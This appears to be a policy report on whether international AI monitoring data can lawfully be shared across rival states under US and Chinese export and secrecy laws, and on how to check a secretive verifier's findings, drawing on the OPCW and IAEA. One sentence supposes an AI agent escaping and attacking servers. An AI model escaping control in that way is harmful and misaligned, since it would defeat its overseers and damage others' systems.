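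| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The mathematics, the proof software and the network tap | Hidden details of the run; a false proof could pass | Proof of concept by about 2029 if the open problems prove solvable |

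## Do export controls and secrecy laws allow the data to be shared with rival states?

A secure store would be useless if contributors could not lawfully send data to it. US export controls apply to information as well as goods, so Company B, the American developer with a three-month training run to report, might need a licence before a foreign official could read its file. A Chinese developer would need permission from its own government.

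### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover information only if it is "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from a Pentagon agency that reviews sensitive exports, defines this as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Blueprints, manuals, conversations and what a visitor sees in a factory can all qualify.

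Technology subject to export controls needs a licence only in some cases, depending on whether it matches an entry on the government's control list, where it is going and who will use it.

Sharing information can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, showing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A similar rule applies abroad, so if a secretariat in Geneva lawfully received a controlled American manual, letting a Chinese analyst read it would be a re-export to China.

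One exemption lets foreign organisations share technology with employees of other nationalities after screening them. But the bureau presumes that an employee is a risk if they have substantive contacts in China or any other country under a US arms embargo, and regular travel there counts as such contact. A Chinese analyst who went home every New Year would probably fail the screening. That would make it hard to pair analysts from rival countries on the same file.

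The regulations do not cover unclassified technology that its owner has made available to everyone without restriction, or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. Company B could therefore generally post a training method on the internet without a licence, even though the Chinese army could read it there, but might need a licence to send the same document to a secretariat that had promised to keep it secret.

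Company B could also keep an encrypted file on the secretariat's servers without exporting it. The regulations exempt unclassified technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. The export happens when Company B hands over the key. This arrangement would suit records that stay encrypted unless a dispute arises. It is less clear how the exemption applies to secret sharing, or to an enclave abroad that decrypts a file without showing it to anyone.

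### Which records the rules would catch

Most of what a secretariat needs for routine checks probably falls outside the definition of "technology". The judgements in this table follow from that definition, because the bureau does not appear to have ruled on AI monitoring data.

| Record | Likely to fall under the rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts; size and dates of training runs | Very unlikely | Nobody needs them to build or run anything |
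| Site addresses | Very unlikely | The same |
| Floor plans, cooling and network layouts | Possibly | They can show how to install or operate an advanced cluster |
| Training methods and code | Probably | A developer could use them to build a similar model |
| Unpublished model weights | Almost certainly | They are what a rival needs to run the model |
| Incident reports | General lessons: unlikely. Working attack code: probably | The code could help someone build a cyber weapon |

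A record can be very sensitive even if export law does not restrict it. The address of a hidden data centre does not reveal how to build one, so export controls would not stop Company B from reporting it, although an enemy could use it to aim a missile. If the site belonged to the army or an intelligence agency, the address might be classified, and officials would have to clear its release under separate secrecy rules.

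In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the unpublished weights of advanced models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to the export control list. The Trump administration never enforced the entry, and it was removed in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of a new chip rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The government can still require a licence for weights by writing to a particular company.

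Incident reports have an exemption. The control list covers technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but it exempts information exchanged with people responsible for fixing a vulnerability or responding to a cyber incident. A secretariat that coordinated repairs among developers would fit that description well, but one that only filed reports to check compliance might not.

### The licence exception for inspectors

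The United States has partly solved this problem for two inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW. Its licence exception GOV, reprinted in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives companies standing permission to deal with them.

The IAEA clause covers only "commodities or software", such as cameras and seals, which the agency can send on to any country as long as it keeps control of them. The OPCW clause also covers information, authorising exports "for official international inspection and verification use", including "controlled technology relating to a CWC inspection site". Foreign inspectors may therefore look at American equipment and discuss it with the plant's staff. The permission applies only if business information stays strictly confidential, and it excludes chemical samples that inspectors collect in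 the United States.

An AI body would need its own clause. The same exception has a more general provision for friendly governments, but an international organisation qualifies only if all its members do. The text names the UN and the World Bank as bodies that do not qualify, and any body that included China would not qualify either.

The OPCW clause would also need several changes to work for AI:

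- It centres on inspection sites, whereas an AI secretariat would receive records at its headquarters every month.
- It would have to authorise analysts by their job, whatever their nationality, or each Chinese analyst might need a separate licence.
- It should list the fields that the secretariat may pass on to members.
- It could exclude model weights, much as the present clause excludes samples, so that inspectors would examine them only in the United States or in a neutral data centre.

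The rules could also limit who may use the secretariat's own computers. Under both clauses, nationals of countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism, such as Iran, need the bureau's approval to use a computer if processors exported under the exception have raised its performance above a set level. An AI body would need powerful chips to re-run samples of training, so an Iranian analyst on its staff might need American permission to use its computers.

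Company B could avoid some of these problems by reporting to the US government, because handing a file to American officials in the United States is not an export. Another part of the exception lets an agency send items abroad for a programme with an international organisation if the programme is authorised by law, but not when the agency merely forwards them for a private company. If a statute required developers to report, the government would probably count as a sender in its own right. The argument for this would be weaker if the reports were voluntary.

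### When a member is under sanctions

If the monitoring body had 100 members, including Iran, sanctions would not make it impossible to share data with all of them. Iran already belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and receives the information that every member is entitled to under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An AI body could tell Iran that State A had carried out one unapproved run of between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because that finding contains no technology. But the network layout that inspectors used to reach the finding might be controlled. Showing an Iranian official a controlled document counts as an export to Iran, even in a guarded reading room.

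If the secretariat sent the layout anyway, its immunity would probably protect it from American courts, but Company B has no immunity. If the company had known that its file would go on to Iran, prosecutors could argue that the company had exported it there. Company B would therefore want a licence that expressly covered onward transfers, or a treaty that prevented members from obtaining such documents.

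The US Treasury runs separate sanctions, which restrict services and payments as well as technology. It has issued general licences for the official business of the UN and its related organisations. An AI body outside the UN system would need its own licence before American companies could safely help it serve Iranian officials.

### Permission from Beijing

China has at least four sets of rules that could apply to a developer's records, and different offices enforce them.

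| Record | Law | Who would have to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial records that the authorities class as "important data" | Data Security Law (2021) and the rules on sending data abroad | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| State secrets, such as a military cluster's size or location | State Secrets Law, revised in 2024 | The responsible ministry or provincial government, or the armed forces |
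| Technical documents about controlled goods or technologies | Export Control Law (2020) and related rules | Ministry of Commerce |
| Data that a foreign court or police force has requested | Data Security Law, Article 36 | The competent Chinese authority |

"Important data" means data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice classifying the data as important. A national register of AI chips would be an obvious candidate for such a notice.

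Before sending important data abroad, a company in China must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, which has 45 working days to complete it and can take longer. An incident report would therefore arrive far too late to warn anyone. The Cyberspace Administration considers the laws of the recipient's country and how well the recipient protects data, and it requires a contract that limits onward transfers. A secretariat that shared data with 100 governments would find it hard to sign that contract.

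Article 36 might not cover the secretariat, because it is neither a court nor a police force. But a cautious company would ask before relying on that, because passing state secrets to foreigners can lead to a long prison sentence.

These laws would stop a Chinese company from sharing data on its own, but they would hardly bind the Chinese government if it wanted to take part. The government could collect the records itself, decide what to release and send it under a treaty. It already declares chemical plants to the OPCW and lets inspectors visit them. The Uppsala proposal that companies volunteer readings from their machines would be much harder to carry out in China, because each company would need official approval or risk punishment.

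China also has controls similar to America's deemed-export rules. Its Export Control Law covers technical documents about controlled goods, and applies even when a Chinese citizen or company provides them to a foreigner inside China. Foreign inspectors at a Chinese data centre could therefore need an exemption from China as well as one from the United States.

### The order against Anthropic

The US government can quickly change what counts as an export. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

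US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

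Two parts of the order were new, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology, not just its weights or source code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

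If remote use counts as an export, export controls can apply even when foreign testers never see a model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a Google model in 2026 without seeing its weights. If a similar letter had covered that model, Google would have needed a licence to let the institute send it prompts. International inspectors testing an American model would face the same problem.

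Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)). One department could therefore halt part of an international inspection programme without consulting the diplomats who had negotiated it. A law carrying out an AI treaty would need to exempt treaty inspections from such letters. Chip counts and run dates are safer even without an exemption, because these letters can apply only to items that the export regulations already cover.

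### The November rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security brought in a rule against this on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Ordinary recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Sales of the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale as the rule requires.

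Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

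To comply with export controls, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power each one uses. An AI secretariat would also want these records. Licences for chip sales to the Gulf may produce even more data. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that the expected conditions included activity logs, audits and American inspections. Export controls can therefore create a monitoring system, but its records go to a single government.

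### Restricting a rival while exchanging data with it

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of plans for a channel through which the United States and China would rapidly warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Five days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its chip rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

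Export controls are compatible with sharing monitoring data because knowing how many chips a rival has does not give the rival any more. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept an embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated limits on missiles during those years, and they exchanged detailed data about them under the INF Treaty. Warning a rival about a dangerous flaw can also protect the country that gives the warning, since an AI agent that escapes in Shanghai could attack a server in Chicago.

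The conflict begins when one side could use the data to enforce its embargo. Suppose China declares 50,000 Nvidia chips at a site and lists their serial numbers. American investigators could trace each chip to the dealer who smuggled it, arrest the dealer and close the route. If a data centre in Malaysia reported how much computing power it rented to Chinese customers, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could use the report to decide which export licences to refuse. Chinese companies would have good reason not to declare smuggled chips, which are among the hardest for anyone else to count.

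The members could forbid the use of declared data in export-control cases. Washington would then have to ignore lawfully received evidence of smuggling, which Congress might not accept. China could instead declare only the total computing power at each site, but the secretariat could no longer find undeclared chips by matching serial numbers with a manufacturer's sales.

The American embargo isn't total, which leaves some room for a bargain. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip sales to China if the buyer has adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The United States could offer more such sales in return for declarations. Opponents would object that this exchange would give China more of the chips the United States wants to limit.

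### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and AI

A sceptic could conclude that export controls rule out a shared store, because the controls exist to keep sensitive technology from rivals and a store with Chinese analysts and Iranian members would share it with them. A company that misjudged the rules would also risk prosecution, and the Commerce Department could change them overnight by letter.

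The case that export controls bar sharing is convincing for weights, code and training methods, but weak for chip counts, training run sizes and dates, which the regulations probably don't cover. A secretariat could do much of its routine work with such data alone, and would need controlled technology mainly for inspections and disputes.

Others would answer that governments wrote these rules and can change them. The Chemical Weapons Convention brought rival states into one inspection system, and the United States adapted its export rules to fit. This precedent shows that the legal problem can be solved, though the solution was slow and incomplete. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and routine inspections of American companies began only in 2000. Congress also banned sending samples to foreign laboratories, a restriction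 that other countries could cite to limit inspections on their own territory.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production sites and accept visits, while letting them shield secrets unrelated to compliance.

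The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not reliably catch cheats, because a weapons programme can look much like ordinary medical research. He also said the visits would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. By then, American officials could draw on a confidentiality law, a licence exception and a year of industrial inspections under the chemical treaty. The protocol therefore failed because the US government objected to the inspections themselves, not because nobody knew how to write the legal exceptions.

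Industry also responded differently to the two agreements. The main American chemical manufacturers' association had helped shape the chemical treaty and lobbied for it, but drug companies strongly opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Like a new drug, a new AI model may depend on a few secrets that a visitor could carry away.

Iran and several other countries also wanted the protocol to limit Western export controls on biological equipment sold to treaty members. The United States feared that the protocol would weaken those controls. China could make a similar demand in AI talks by refusing to declare its chips while the United States blocks it from buying more.

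An AI agreement's central rule would partly determine whether it ends up like the chemical treaty or the biological protocol. A ban on military or other dangerous uses would resemble the biological case, because compliance depends on what a model is for. A limit on the size of training runs would be closer to the chemical case, because inspectors could check much of it using quantities and dates, which export law barely restricts.

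## Can findings be trusted if the data behind them stay secret?

The safeguards that stop rivals from reading the pooled data also stop everyone else from checking the secretariat's conclusions. Members would have to decide how much to trust an accusation or an all-clear from an organisation that cannot show its evidence. A secretive body might still be right more often than an open one, because governments would share more information with it.

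### The case for a bank vault

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that governments often know another country has broken a rule but keep quiet, because publishing the evidence would let others adapt in harmful ways. The target of a wiretap, for example, would change its phones. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma.

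When the United States revealed its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won support abroad and at home. The following March, the director of the CIA warned that the disclosures had impaired America's ability to collect intelligence. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a book review, mentions another case in which Bosnian Serbs destroyed mass graves after Germany released surveillance photographs of them.

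Companies' secrets cause the same difficulty. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to provide its firms' input costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union could not tell whether this was true or an excuse to hide a violation.

A government could publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, but it usually has a stake in the outcome, so others may suspect that it is manipulating them. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body act as a "bank vault". It would receive the details, check them against other sources and publish only its conclusions. The body could also use a tip to decide where to send inspectors, then publish what they found without revealing the tip.

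A government will share its information if the likely benefit exceeds the likely harm, so security does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the systems useful because most other states could not get in.

### Does secrecy bring in more information?

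The book uses interviews and data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information. The data show which organisations keep secrets, but not whether secrecy changed anyone's behaviour, so Carnegie and Carson compare organisations before and after they changed their confidentiality rules.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, applied this approach to the IAEA. Before the early 1990s, the agency mainly verified members' reports on their own nuclear activities. After it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency began to accept intelligence from members about one another. Carnegie and Carson collected data on these disclosures and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. According to their paper, stronger protection for intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

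Using every case prevents the researchers from picking only convenient ones, but the timing of the agency's rule change was not random. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, and it could also have affected both outcomes directly. The shock of Iraq gave governments a new reason to share intelligence, and in 1997 a model protocol gave inspectors wider access. The number of suspected facilities is also hard to interpret, because it can fall when countries stop building secret plants or when they get better at hiding them.

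Results from other organisations make coincidence less likely. Carnegie and Carson found that members of the World Trade Organization disclosed more commercial secrets after it improved its protections, and that trade deepened in industries where such secrets are common. They also studied the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, which weakened its confidentiality after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. If sharing rises when protection improves and falls when it weakens, a general trend is less likely to explain the changes. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that secrecy encourages sharing, but weaker evidence that it reduces violations.

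The theory covers only part of what a store of AI monitoring data would hold. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to withhold evidence against themselves and their friends, however secure the store is, so good confidentiality would not make a state report its own forbidden training run. It might persuade the United States to pass on intelligence about an undeclared data centre in China, and it would make an honest state more willing to hand over records that clear it of an accusation.

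### The influence of whoever supplies the tips

Carnegie and Carson warn that secrecy gives the states with the best intelligence a subtle form of influence. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country. According to the summary of their findings in *Briefly Noted*, the agency has consequently increased its scrutiny of countries outside the American alliance system, such as Iran, and paid less attention to US allies such as Pakistan. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not make this evidence public.

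An AI secretariat could be right about every case it investigates and still give a distorted picture. Suppose State A and State B each commit five violations. State C, an ally of State B, has good satellites and reports four of State A's violations but none of State B's. The secretariat investigates the four tips and confirms them all. Members see four proven violations by State A and none by State B, and if the source of the tips is secret, they cannot tell that the difference comes from what State C chose to report.

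The secretariat would also depend on its suppliers for accurate data. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the IAEA's growing use of outside information could seriously damage the agency's credibility if it did not vet and handle that information carefully. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

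An enforcer may have a reason to hide violations it has confirmed. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule by revealing how often states break it and by making each violation seem more threatening to others. A secretariat that believed this might try to save the agreement by keeping quiet about a forbidden run. If only its staff could see the data, members might never find out.

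### What can outsiders check?

The test-ban system makes this kind of concealment difficult because every member can examine the raw signals and draw its own conclusions. The CTBTO stresses that the data belong to the member states, and its network connects more than 100 national data centres. The organization gives countries without much expertise a software package, "NDC in a box", and trains their staff to use it. If the experts in Vienna missed an explosion or misread an earthquake, seismologists in another country could point to the signal.

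An AI body that announced only "compliant" or "not compliant" would give outsiders no data to examine. If it announced that State A complied with the limit on training runs last year, for example, they could not check that finding against the evidence.

| Reader | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Large state with its own satellites and spies | Whether its own intelligence on State A's data centres fits the verdict | Most of what happened inside them |
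| Small state | Whether the verdict fits public estimates of State A's chips | Whether the secretariat's evidence supports it |
| Company with no access to the store | Whether a competitor's new model seems too capable for a permitted run (a weak test, since better methods also help) | The actual size of the run |
| Public | Whether later events contradict the verdict | Nearly everything |

Readers' trust matters most when the secretariat makes an accusation. Suppose a small state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that State A cheated. It believes the secretariat catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states. If the secretariat accuses State A, the chance that State A really cheated is

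(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

The small state might also think there is a one-in-five chance that politics decides the verdict, in which case the secretariat is equally likely to accuse or clear State A, whether or not State A cheated. The secretariat would then accuse 74 per cent of cheats and 14 per cent of honest states, and an accusation would raise the small state's estimate of the chance that State A cheated only to 37 per cent. The distrust affects an all-clear much less, since the estimate after one would rise only from about 2 per cent to about 3.

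### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, during Syria's civil war, an attack killed 43 civilians in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week later. Syria and its ally Russia argued that rebels had staged the attack. The OPCW's fact-finding mission had to judge an event that governments had already used to justify military action.

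The mission released an interim report in July 2018 and a final report in March 2019. The final report found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who. The OPCW kept witnesses anonymous for their safety and did not name the outside experts it had consulted, to shield them from pressure.

In May 2019, a website run by academics who doubted the official account published an internal engineering assessment by an OPCW employee, Ian Henderson. Two gas cylinders had been found in Douma, one on a bed beneath a damaged roof and the other on a balcony. Henderson thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. This would point to the rebels, who had no aircraft. The OPCW's final report did not mention his conclusion.

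Brendan Whelan, who had drafted much of the interim report, accuses a few OPCW officials of manipulating the investigation to reach a conclusion they had already chosen. Whelan (2026) says the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also left out the finding that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site were no higher than in the natural environment. He asked several times to meet the director-general, Fernando Arias, who eventually replied by reminding him of his secrecy agreement.

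A panel that met Whelan in October 2019 sided with him. The Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) records the panel's view that many of the Douma inspectors took no part in the work after returning from Syria and did not see the final report before its release. In a document circulated at the United Nations (2020), an inspector describes "serious misgivings" within the team by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had happened.

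The OPCW rejects this account. According to SABC News, Arias said the organisation had left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate. Henderson's document went instead to a new team whose job was to identify those responsible.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) adds that neither man had seen all the evidence. Henderson was not a member of the mission and had helped it only in a minor role. Whelan never went to Douma, because he had not completed the required training. He agreed in writing to the interim report before leaving in August 2018. The mission did most of its analysis over the next seven months, with help from outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

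The investigators interviewed 29 people, but Henderson and Whelan did not cooperate. Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing files classified as Highly Protected. Whelan had discussed similarly classified information with staff who did not need to know it. The investigators could not prove that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

In late 2025, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, overturned the OPCW's sanctions against Whelan. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process, and it awarded him €20,000 in damages. The tribunal did not rule on the Douma attack, as *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a sympathetic account by kevorkalmassian, acknowledges. Whelan's supporters nevertheless celebrated the decision as proof that he was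 right about the attack.

In an email that the OPCW submitted to the tribunal, a senior official told staff that Arias's instructions about Whelan were "to not engage with this person". This supports Whelan's complaint that managers would not listen to him, but it does not show that they were wrong about the chemistry.

The leaked papers also do not show that anyone staged the attack. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), whose author has written a book rejecting the staging theory, points out that Whelan's own draft did not rule out a chemical attack. It adds that the final report addressed most of the material he was supposedly prevented from publishing. In 2023, the OPCW's new team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. That finding did little to persuade people who already distrusted the OPCW, because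 it came from the same organisation. Outsiders still cannot check Whelan's complaint about the toxicologists against the mission's complete file.

### Why secrecy favoured the attackers

The OPCW's best defence was that its critics had seen only part of the evidence, but it could not publish the rest without breaking its promises to witnesses, experts and member states. Meanwhile, the critics were free to release whichever papers helped them. WikiLeaks released ten papers over several weeks in late 2019, which gave activists time to build theories around each one.

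A member state can do the same with documents it has lawfully received. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential OPCW laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal. The report mentioned BZ, a chemical that Western armies had used, and Lavrov suggested that BZ was the real poison. Days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to test the laboratory's work. The OPCW could correct Lavrov by revealing one detail of its quality checks. To answer a similar claim about a training run, an AI secretariat might have to reveal the site or the developer.

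New evidence could eventually provide an outside check on the OPCW's findings on Syria. Since Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, Syria's new authorities have let investigators visit more than 20 suspected chemical weapons sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. But a monitoring body cannot count on a change of government to provide evidence that confirms its findings.

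### When the rules themselves are secret

The OPCW publishes its treaty, its confidentiality policy and the mandates of its investigators, so critics can at least argue about whether it followed them. The US government has kept even the rules of its AI testing programme secret. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it.

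The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse, the identity of the "trusted partners" and the government's legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, in a letter that became public in early November.

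The Bot Mutiny article *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which cover 30 records totalling 60 pages. One record is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government is withholding it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within the government.

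Some secrecy in model testing is reasonable, since developers should not see the test questions in advance. But that does not explain why the public cannot know which models the framework covers or its legal basis. If an international body kept its rules similarly secret, small states could not even ask whether it had treated two countries alike.

### Ways to check a secret finding

An AI body could publish its methods and keep only the data secret. Outsiders could then run its software on data from invented data centres, some with hidden training runs, and measure how often it missed a cheat or accused an honest operator. They might find that a threshold was set carelessly or worked badly on one country's chips. But they could not tell whether the real data were accurate or complete. A cheat could also use the published software to practise evading detection, although the secretariat could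 explain how it samples records without revealing which ones it will choose.

If the secretariat published its uncertainty, members would know how strong the evidence was. It could replace "not compliant" with a statement that it was 90 per cent sure State A had carried out an unapproved run, that the main doubt concerned a gap in the meter readings, and that two experts disagreed. Had the OPCW summarised its internal disagreements and explained how it resolved them, the later leaks would have revealed less. However, the accused state would quote every doubt, and a few findings would not be enough to show whether the secretariat's percentages were reliable. A body that was right only 70 per cent of the time would still have about a 15 per cent chance of being right in at least nine of its first ten cases.

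A panel of cleared experts from rival countries could examine the evidence, list the facts they all accepted, and explain their disagreements without identifying sites. If State A's nominee agreed that a 40-day training run had taken place, State A could hardly dismiss the meter readings as an American invention. But governments can instruct their experts, and a hostile government can shut a panel down. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on sanctions against North Korea, which had operated since 2009 and included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council.

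Auditors would be better suited to a complaint like Whelan's. They could check whether the people who wrote the final report had the toxicologists' opinion, whether they recorded a reason for leaving it out, and whether anyone heard the staff who objected. The employment tribunal examined some of this, but only in a dispute over Whelan's punishment and more than five years after the OPCW censured him. An AI body could let staff take such complaints directly to an outside auditor with full access to the files, which would give them a lawful alternative to leaking. An auditor can establish that analysts followed the rules without knowing whether their scientific judgement was right. Members would have to agree on who appoints the auditor.

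The same auditor could reduce the quiet influence of states that supply intelligence. Each year it could publish how many investigations began with a member's tip and how many with the secretariat's own data, leaving out any figure that would identify a source. It could also check whether the secretariat investigated similar tips with equal care, whichever country they concerned. But the auditor could not detect when a government had withheld a tip.

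Publishing the records after a fixed term would let historians judge the secretariat, and officials who expected this might take more care. Carnegie and Carson can describe the CIA's worries about Cuba because researchers can now read its once-secret memos. But a company that lost its market after a false accusation would gain little from learning ten years later that the evidence was poor. Publishing records later also conflicts with deleting them early so that they cannot be stolen. The secretariat could keep a sealed file for each accusation and delete routine records, but outsiders could not then re-examine its all-clears.

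Cryptographic proofs that anyone could check would help small states most. A government with one ordinary computer could confirm that a hidden training record stayed under the limit, without trusting the secretariat or owning satellites. It would still need reason to believe that the proof software was sound and that the developer had not left out another run. Proofs also work only for questions stated exactly. If State A split one large training run into hundreds of smaller jobs, the members would first have to agree when such jobs count as a single run.
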